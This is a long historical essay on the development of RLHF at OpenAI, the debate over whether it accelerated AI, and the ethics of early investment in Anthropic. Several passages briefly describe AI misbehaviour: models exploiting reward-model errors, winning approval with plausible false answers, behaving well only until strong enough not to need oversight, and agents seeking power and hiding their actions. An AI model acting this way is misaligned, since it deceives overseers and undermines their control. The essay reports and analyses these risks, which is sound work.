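Next the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 comparisons between pairs. From these comparisons a second program, the *reward model*, learned to give every answer a score. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person will prefer one answer to the other:

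P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a contractor prefers A is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

Finally, the model answers prompts from customers, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training produces answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model diverged from the one trained by imitation.

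People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they could not have written either, so a model trained on their comparisons can learn to write better answers than they can. But the model learns to produce whatever raters approve of, and they may approve of a false answer if it looks right.

### From simulated robots to a chatbot

Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using a program to imitate the human raters, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human judgements would be more compelling. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes their experiments with simple simulated agents, in which 5,000 human judgements took about five hours, or roughly $36 of labour at the American minimum wage. Three of the paper's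 six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind.

Alec Radford helped Christiano build a language prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, and his team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the work of applying it. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike, who came from DeepMind, replaced him.

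InstructGPT came out of this work in early 2022. Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, Leike and Jacob Hilton, describe it as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team.

A parallel project led more directly to ChatGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it could use to search, follow links and quote passages, and trained it to answer questions with references. People compared about 21,500 pairs of its answers. Raters preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators it had learned from 56 per cent of the time. The paper's acknowledgements credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, with suggesting the project.

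John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who specialised in reinforcement learning, also worked on WebGPT. Richard Ngo, then a colleague, recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman gave reasons to see it as an alignment project, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him.

Schulman later led the creation of ChatGPT. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, so the next version of WebGPT clearly had to hold a conversation. His team built it on GPT-3.5, a stronger model that had finished training at the beginning of 2022. They eventually played down the browsing because the model had already learned so much. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus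 the Web".

OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly on 30 November 2022. According to a press account that Willison quotes, many employees did not notice, including some who worked on safety. Others bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

### Christiano's defence

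Christiano published his defence that same January. He mainly argued that researchers should solve the basic problem before the harder ones. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in what would go wrong if people did it with very capable systems. For example, a model might give answers that people cannot evaluate, or behave well only until it is strong enough not to need their approval. Christiano hoped that a working version of the simple method would persuade people to study its failures.

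The more ambitious proposals would also have required somebody to build RLHF first, because they need a model that can learn from costly human judgements. In *debate*, which Irving favoured, two AI systems argue about the right answer in front of a human judge. In *recursive reward modelling*, AI assistants help people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone.

Christiano considered the objection that RLHF covers up problems by training a model to stop doing things that look bad. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it helps them create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He took more seriously the claim that training on human evaluations can never make powerful AI safe. If that were true, most of the benefits he listed would not be real, but he thought the arguments for it were too weak to establish it. He also warned against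 treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

On acceleration, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitation worked nearly as well. He expected its commercial importance to grow, but thought other people would certainly have developed it by then. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so he expected any acceleration they caused by accident to be small too. He also argued that holding back progress now makes later progress more abrupt (the overhang argument). And he thought it generally unwise to delay AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

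Christiano later added a footnote, after readers had interpreted the post in very different ways. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and had brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two figures are consistent. If he sped up four years of progress by 0.3 per cent, the gain is

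0.003 × 4 × 365 ≈ 4.4 days.

He added that in some sense this is a big acceleration. For one researcher, it certainly is.

He pointed out the biggest weakness in his case himself, in the comments. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they turned out to need models about 100 times larger. In the meantime there was not much to do with the basic method except improve products. He admitted that he could have waited for somebody else to develop it and worked on approaches better suited to small models. He also thought that safety researchers had probably done more harm by helping to train large language models than by developing RLHF.

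By 2023 he had also signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He confirmed this only in 2026, in the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, though he disputes a critic's reading of the terms. He may have held something back in his 2023 defence, but he wrote in the comments that one could reasonably consider the launch of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

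### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Habryka, who has since come to doubt the whole community's influence, was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant two months after ChatGPT's launch. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove a barrier to selling language models. He recalled Christiano and others objecting that companies would already be working on it if that were true, though he said he might be misremembering the details. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that his team had just done it before it was a big deal commercially.

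Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He argued that transformers, GPT-3, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI had all affected investment too, and that credit assigned Habryka's way would add up to more than 100%. He thought ChatGPT had revealed how good language models already were, and that people would have found this out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

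It then turned out that they had different totals in mind. Habryka's guess for all AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. On those figures, ChatGPT's share was between

10 ÷ 500 = 2 per cent and 10 ÷ 200 = 5 per cent.

Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree to that. He guessed that 2–5 per cent more investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

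He didn't show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a rough check is possible. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5 per cent more spending for one year would gain

0.02 × 52 ≈ 1 week to 0.05 × 52 ≈ 2.6 weeks.

Extra money usually buys less than that, because good researchers are scarce and the best ideas already have funding. So "less than a week" is on the low side but not absurd.

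Habryka thought that ChatGPT's money would do more harm than most AI investment, because more of it would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. His guess was three to five times as much harm per dollar. Applying this to Christiano's one to two weeks gives

3 × 1 = 3 weeks to 5 × 2 = 10 weeks.

This calculation is only an illustration, since it multiplies one man's guess by another's and Christiano did not endorse the multiplier. Habryka's own estimate for ChatGPT was 8–16 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that it had changed the race drastically, and he expected the first wave of investment to attract more. Christiano separately guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT.

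Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than their estimates of a "few days" and 8–16 weeks suggest, because the estimates cover different things. Christiano's is for one person's work over four years, while Habryka's is for ChatGPT, which depended on GPT-3.5, a new interface and the decision to launch as well as on RLHF. If half of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF, Habryka's range implies 4–8 weeks for RLHF, to which many people besides Christiano contributed. Habryka said that his total was not enormously far from Christiano's.

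Their inputs were very uncertain. One commenter thought the investment total was much too high, and guessed the major technology companies would spend about $50 billion on AI in 2023. Adding the $100 billion Habryka had allowed for start-ups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent of that. A smaller total makes ChatGPT's effect larger, unless the $10 billion was also too high. Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 per cent, when he read that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

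Besides the lost weeks, he worried most that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. He thought that Google and Microsoft as a whole were much less careful than the AGI labs, and that regulation would be much harder to pass once both were committed. Another reader expected regulation to become easier to pass, because large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and a series of startling products might make the public take the danger seriously.

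### How much of the success was due to RLHF?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good conversations. Habryka did not think so, and suspected that this was their real disagreement.

OpenAI sold developers two models that allow a partial test of RLHF's effect. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

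The test is imperfect because the older model had also benefited from human feedback, having learned from the answers that reviewers rated highest, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. A third commenter objected that average performance on ordinary tasks is the wrong measure anyway. A large company cares a great deal about how its chatbot responds when users try to provoke it, and two models that handle normal requests about equally well can respond very differently to provocation.

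The interface clearly mattered. ChatGPT was free, and anyone could use it by typing into a box, while the earlier models were mainly for developers. Schulman told Patel that a chat window on top of OpenAI's latest instruction-following model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although that model was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. But the conversational format also improved the training. Contractors had struggled to judge what counted as completing a text helpfully, but they already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk. Training on their judgements gave the model a more coherent personality and made it behave more sensibly.

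In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot code-named Sydney to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if Branwen was right, a chatbot needed RLHF to be a product that a company could sell. Christiano thought that Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, because Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though they lacked RLHF.

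Ngo later stated as fact that Sydney "wasn't trained with RLHF", but in the original discussion this was only Gwern's guess. Schulman recalled in his interview that the first versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI adapted to follow instructions sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI's instruction-following work at the time used reinforcement learning, so a chatbot could evidently misbehave in this way even after RLHF.

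The best numbers come from InstructGPT, and Ngo uses them against Christiano. OpenAI had announced that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo quotes this, adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning, and cites the chart at the start of the paper. If he were right, this would be very strong evidence, because a model trained with RLHF would have beaten one trained by imitation that was more than 100 times larger.

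But Ngo appears to have misread the chart. It plots how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. According to the caption and the paper's summary, the small InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3, which had not been trained on demonstrations or comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that it beat the supervised model. The famous result therefore reflects both supervised learning and RLHF, and cannot show how much RLHF added.

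Comparing models of equal size answers that question better. At 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to the supervised model in 73 per cent. So imitation closed part of the gap, but RLHF improved on it further. This supports Ngo's conclusion that RLHF made a substantial difference, though the evidence is weaker than what he cites.

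Barnes suggested to Ngo that the result was probably inflated because InstructGPT had been trained to please the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this by asking contractors who had supplied no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. But both groups came from the same agencies, so the check does not show that the public would agree.

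It also doesn't show that the best possible supervised training would have lost. Schulman, who knew the project best, said that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough to make something like ChatGPT. He said several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have got "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial" and a bit more like reinforcement learning. His position is roughly halfway between Christiano's and Habryka's.

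A year earlier, Nakano and colleagues had tested human comparisons with and without reinforcement learning. When they trained WebGPT with reinforcement learning, people preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 58 per cent of the time. They also had the imitation-only model write 64 answers and used a reward model, trained on human comparisons, to choose the best. People preferred the chosen answer to the imitation-only model's single answer 68 per cent of the time. Human comparisons clearly helped, but in this case reinforcement learning was not the best way to use them.

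Christiano's remark about the bottom line is also hard to reconcile with a paper he co-wrote. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, though this rests on the same mixed comparison with plain GPT-3. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 units of compute, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. The researchers concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in the alignment of existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones. The paper came out about eight months before ChatGPT, and a company reading it would have learned that alignment research was a cheap way to improve its product.

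### What later events have settled

Habryka was right that ChatGPT would draw enormous sums into AI, and his guess of $10 billion no longer looks extravagant. Ngo notes that five technology companies' capital spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production. But this doesn't show how much would have been invested in AI without ChatGPT.

By Schulman's account, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have woken people up anyway, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by about 15 weeks, and AGI by less, since progress depends on more than money. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would then be too high. This assumption helps ChatGPT's defenders more than RLHF's, because OpenAI also used human feedback to make GPT-4 usable.

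There is also evidence that RLHF was more than a minor detail in making chatbots. At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis expected it to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano could still reply that another technique would have worked nearly as well, and he maintains in his footnote that people overestimate RLHF for this reason.

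It is much less clear that somebody else would have developed RLHF soon. Habryka pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had done so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same team. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. He overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind described in a paper two months before ChatGPT's launch. But Irving had brought his experience with the method from OpenAI to DeepMind, so Sparrow was not an independent discovery either.

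Christiano thought the person most likely to have invented the method independently was Schulman, who already worked on reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. After ChatGPT, every company had an obvious reason to copy the method, so nobody can now observe what outsiders would have done on their own. As Ngo says, the people most likely to have done it instead were also alignment researchers with the same excuse, so the argument may clear Christiano individually but not the community.

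Christiano, Irving and Leike had all justified RLHF as the first step towards ways of supervising AI that is more capable than people. Ngo argues that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He thinks Anthropic, for example, handed more and more of the judging to AI systems without developing a principled way for people to check them. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective, which few others of similar influence have done, but finds it defensive.

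In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of its controlling non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a seat on the committee that oversees safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credited him with foundational work on RLHF. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that companies now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Recent incidents suggested to him that this could lead agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He was writing about reinforcement learning in general and did not say whether the success of RLHF had helped bring the industry to this point. His larger fear was that rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, a risk he put at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

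## Anthropic: investors who feared AI and funded a third lab

Dario Amodei and several of the colleagues who had built GPT-3 with him left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in early 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led the first round of investment. He has spent years funding efforts to stop AI from ending humanity, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held the Puerto Rico conference that Elon Musk attended before OpenAI existed. Tallinn had helped to spread the warnings about AI, and from the start he had mixed feelings about funding a third lab.

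### Who paid, and when

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May. Besides Tallinn, the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Remmelt Ellen, Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Amodei said in the announcement that the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit, which made clear that Anthropic would not only study safety.

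The second round followed in 2022 and was much larger, at $580 million. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, as its leader. Two of his colleagues took part, and so did Tallinn. According to Tallinn, FTX bought $500 million of shares that carried no votes. That was

500 ÷ 580 ≈ 86 per cent

of the round, and about 71 per cent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. FTX collapsed that November.

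People often treat the two rounds as one. Ellen's essay on Anthropic's "moderate accelerationists" originally listed Bankman-Fried with Moskovitz and Tallinn as a founding investor. Ellen corrected this after Tallinn pointed out that FTX arrived when the company was "well on its way". The distinction matters for assigning blame, because Bankman-Fried's money expanded an existing lab, and only the first round could have affected whether the lab existed at all. People make a similar mistake about DeepMind when they count Tallinn among its first backers.

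Tallinn's current stake in Anthropic is uncertain. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who interviewed him for the podcast *Manifold* in April 2026, had asked an AI for an estimate, and it gave about $10 billion plus a permanent observer's seat on the board. Hsu warned that this could be totally wrong, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. Tallinn clearly did very well, though. A 2026 Forbes.kz article is titled *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire").

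### "Displace money that doesn't care"

Tallinn came to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays he began reading around 2008. He wrote software to put them in order and cut off the comments where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. He told Hsu that he eventually decided "this man can write faster than I can read" and emailed Yudkowsky. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009, and that Tallinn, who had been sceptical, left convinced. He later met Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky's essays helped Anthropic find its lead investor, much as his conference had helped DeepMind find Peter Thiel.

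By April 2023, Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor that month. A promising AI company will take money from somebody. If that money comes from a person who fears AI, the founders have one fewer investor pressing them to launch products quickly, and they have to listen to someone who asks about the risks.

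He had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, where he met Amodei regularly, but never put money into the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately. He thought a lab focused on safety was great, but also thought, "this is proliferation", because one more competitor could speed everybody up.

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Instead he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute who had moved to Open Philanthropy, as "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser joined the board and later resigned, because the position conflicted with Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy. Karnofsky had also left OpenAI's board over a conflict of interest. People who care about AI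 safety tend to have jobs, spouses or causes connected with it, so they are likely to have conflicts of interest as directors of AI companies.

Anthropic didn't sign the 2023 open letter from Tallinn's Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed in all the labs he had funded. "Plan A failed," he said, and he complained of people who were worried about the problem in private but avoided public steps to address it. He still considered Anthropic "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen", but he thought it was dealing with dangerous stuff and wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be.

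His influence shrank further as the company grew. In the 2026 interview he said that each stakeholder had less and less say, that events moved too fast to follow from outside California, and that he didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. His investment had displaced some money from careless investors but, by his own account, had not given him much control over what the company did.

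### Would somebody else have paid?

Tallinn defended his investments in a 2025 discussion of Ellen's essay. He wrote that his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that he thought Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute did much the same. He argued that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning. He added that his donations grow with his wealth, and that if AI advances quickly, his AI shares will be worth more when the world needs those donations more.

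He has a good case that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. Its founders had led the work on the most impressive language model in the world, and other companies founded by former OpenAI staff had found ordinary investors. Fear of AI would not have deterred those investors. Tallinn could hardly remember anyone in the business worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good, except in AI. Ellen, a harsh critic of the company, came to think it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

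The early funding record fits this less neatly. No venture capital firm led either of the first two rounds. Tallinn says this was because the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, was joining its board with the third round. By then ChatGPT had already made investors want AI companies. If Tallinn is right, his money made little difference to whether Anthropic existed, but more to how much freedom the founders had at first. That freedom may have been worth something, but it didn't last long. By April 2023 Google had invested $300 million.

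The argument about donations depends on enormous returns, which Anthropic has produced. The first round valued it at $1 billion, so $10 million would have bought 1 per cent. In the summer of 2025 it was planning a round at $170 billion. Suppose that the sale of new shares had by then reduced the 1 per cent holding to half a per cent (an invented figure). It would be worth

0.005 × $170 billion = $850 million,

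or 85 times the original investment. Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on building AI and surely less than $1 billion on making it safe. A few fortunes of this kind could transform the second figure.

But shares in a private company are hard to sell. Tallinn called this a big constraint on his giving, and admitted that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. Ellen noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes a large part of his donations, had raised its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said about half of his giving did not appear there. These sums are large for the field but small compared with the paper gains. Anthropic's IPO may soon make the shares easier to sell. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5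 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs.

It is also unclear how much good the donations do. Tallinn himself says that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that he can be fairly confident a grant will have an effect, but much less confident that the effect will be good. He told Hsu that much of the safety community's technical research had ended up helping capabilities, as human feedback training did. If so, some of an investor's donations to safety add to the harm from funding a lab instead of offsetting it.

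### Wei Dai says no

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money and for his work on decision theory, could have invested in the same first round. He declined "to avoid contributing to x-risk" (existential risk). He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. The company had invited a number of rationalists and effective altruists to invest, and it seemed to Dai that the company wanted the endorsement their names would imply.

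Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers the terms, investors like him would have put their money into a separate company that held the shares, and its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have had the votes. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He believed that, but pointed out that other arrangements pass the votes on to the investors.

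Dai also refused because he expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. When someone asked him to prove that he had refused on principle and not because he expected a poor return, the earliest public statement he could find was from 2023, two years after the round. He said he had based his opinion of Amodei's views on the private document about the "big blob of compute", and had thought it bad manners to discuss it while it was private. The only evidence of his motive is therefore his own word, though he gave it long before most of the increase in Anthropic's value.

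Another reader asked Dai whether he regretted missing a 350-fold return, given the good the money could do. He said no, because he struggles to find causes he is confident will not backfire and has often regretted his past attempts to direct money to other people. Tallinn faces the same uncertainty but invests and gives the proceeds away. Dai thinks an investment in Anthropic should first be at least "clearly net positive".

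One reader told Dai that his scruples made no difference. Anthropic's founders would get just as rich without him, and he could have invested and said publicly that he did not endorse the company. The reader warned against a "purity spiral". Another member of the community disagreed on four grounds:

- Early investors are much harder to replace than later ones.
- Most of the first employees came because safety people seemed to endorse the company, so the endorsement accounted for a large part of its value.
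- An investor who criticises a company tends to be shut out of later rounds.
- An investor stands to lose a fortune if the government regulates the company properly, and will come under pressure to take its side.

This critic conceded that at least one Anthropic investor had plausibly made the right choice, but thought most had done nothing to counteract these problems.

Tallinn's record weakens the third and fourth points in his own case, since he has openly criticised Anthropic and called for rules that would cost him money. He took the worry about endorsement seriously at the time and discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He still thinks it unclear whether his name helped Anthropic recruit. Venture capitalists could have supplied the same money, but they could not have reassured researchers who were afraid of AI. That reassurance could have mattered a good deal, because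 Anthropic had only about 40 people at the time of the second round, and a handful of excellent researchers who would otherwise have stayed away could have changed its prospects.

### One choice, or a rule that many people follow

Tallinn accepted that his critics had a fair point "from the FDT perspective", and gave Dai's refusal as an example. FDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and others in the community developed. People usually judge a choice by the effects of that one act, but under FDT they consider what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way made the same choice. One vote almost never decides an election, for instance, but 100,000 like-minded people following the same rule about voting easily could.

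Applied to Anthropic, the two methods can give different answers. Suppose ten worried investors are each willing to fund a new lab, and that if one declines, the other nine will cover the gap. Each of them can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing. Now suppose all ten follow a rule of refusing. There is an 80 per cent chance that venture capitalists step in at once, and a 20 per cent chance that the lab opens a year late. The rule then delays the lab by an average of

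0.2 × 52 ≈ 10 weeks,

although each refusal by itself delays it by nothing. (All the numbers are invented.)

Dai turned out not to believe this argument. He replied that he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. Functional decision theory works best for cases such as two copies of a computer program, which must give the same output. People differ in their appetite for risk, their ethics and their opinions of each other, so one person's choice is weak evidence of what another will choose. Dai suspected that the group whose decisions are really correlated with his might contain little more than copies of himself in other possible universes.

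Tallinn answered that he used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies instead of single acts, and that he and Dai plausibly belonged to the same group. Another participant further objected that a refusal based on the theory is linked only to the choices of other people who use it, and that everybody else will invest as before.

The case gives Dai some support. He and Tallinn had similar fears and had both read Yudkowsky for years, yet Tallinn invested and Dai refused. Still, criticizing Tallinn does not require an exotic theory. He led the round publicly, and if that persuaded other investors or employees, he should count those ordinary effects as well as the effects of his own money.

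His main defence also holds up fairly well under the changed method, because the venture capitalists who he says would have put up the money are outside the circle of worried investors. If every worried investor had followed a rule against investing, Anthropic would have lost relatively little money but all of the circle's approval.

### The case for a careful competitor

Anthropic has to justify its existence, whoever funded it. The company has described its strategy as "a calculated bet". In a passage quoted by the Hacker News user kouteiheika, it argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to developers who care less about safety. kouteiheika replied sarcastically that it must be very safe to help the American military kill people. Altman had made much the same argument about Google in 2015, and six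 years later some of his former staff were applying it to a field that included OpenAI.

Anthropic also had a scientific reason to build large models. When it announced its second funding round, it cited its own finding that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and concluded that researchers need to study safety in large models. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, people without access to them cannot observe it. Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025, argues more broadly in his interview with Wiblin that there are ways to reduce the risk "that you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company". His wife is Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in the company's success.

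The most candid defence of Anthropic comes from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy in late 2025, after almost seven years, to help design the character and principles of the company's model, Claude. He thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He argues that a leading lab can set an example in testing for danger, share convincing evidence of that danger, and support sensible regulation, and he judges that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He feels worse about the present world when he imagines it without the company.

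He adds that his decision did not depend on this judgement, because he thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. He admires the work of some people at labs he considers worse than Anthropic. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should only campaign for it to stop, arguing that a pause buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do.

Carlsmith then concedes much to the critics. He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic itself has "a serious chance" of playing an important role in that. He thinks neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. He believes the benefits of AI do not currently justify the risk, and that the only viable excuse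 for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would do it anyway. He also thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to try.

He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked whether investors would simply replace Amodei. Another believed that, as of late 2024, a trust controlled three of the company's five board seats, so investors could not remove him directly. This reader also thought a large enough majority of voting shareholders could change the trust first, but was sure that Tallinn would vote against that. So a lab's shareholders can matter a great deal at such a moment, even if they have little say from day to day.

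Oliver Habryka doubts the whole argument and worries that Anthropic only adds "another player to an AI arms race". On this view, it doesn't help much for Anthropic to be somewhat more careful than OpenAI if OpenAI carries on as before, or speeds up because it has a new rival.

Another critic in the community put rough numbers on the comparison. If the average AI company has an effect on the future of −100 for each dollar it spends, this critic's middle guess for Anthropic was −75. It cared perhaps 15 per cent as much about safety as it should, and most of the others 10 per cent. On those figures, Anthropic improves the world only if it takes enough business, money and talent from worse companies. Let *x* be the fraction of its spending that replaces spending by an average rival. Its net effect per dollar is then

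−75 + 100*x*,

which is positive only if *x* is greater than 0.75. Google's investment suggests that *x* is lower than that, since Google paid Anthropic while continuing to run DeepMind. Carlsmith would presumably dispute the −75 instead, because it leaves little room for the good that a leading lab can do by example. The critic thought there was also a real chance that Anthropic was the worst company of all, if its reputation for safety reassured people enough to prevent regulation.

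Claude's release shows how hard such effects are to measure. Anthropic could have released Claude before ChatGPT but decided not to, which Tallinn and others have counted in its favour. But one commenter guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard of an impressive demonstration of Claude. John Schulman's account, in which ChatGPT grew out of OpenAI's own WebGPT project, makes it less likely that such a demonstration was the main cause, though a rival's progress could still have encouraged OpenAI to launch when it did.

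Tallinn has since told Hsu that Demis Hassabis once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use it to work on safety. He said the plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. He did not mention that he had led the first investment in Anthropic.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

If Anthropic's presence at the frontier is useful, there should be times when it slowed down or helped others to. Tallinn recalled that Amodei and Hassabis both spoke in favour of some kind of slowdown at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Tallinn had long believed that the companies would never regulate themselves, and called this the "first, like, serious counterexample". He hoped it would relieve the pressure on the other companies.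 The restraint was real but brief, since Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with extra safeguards.

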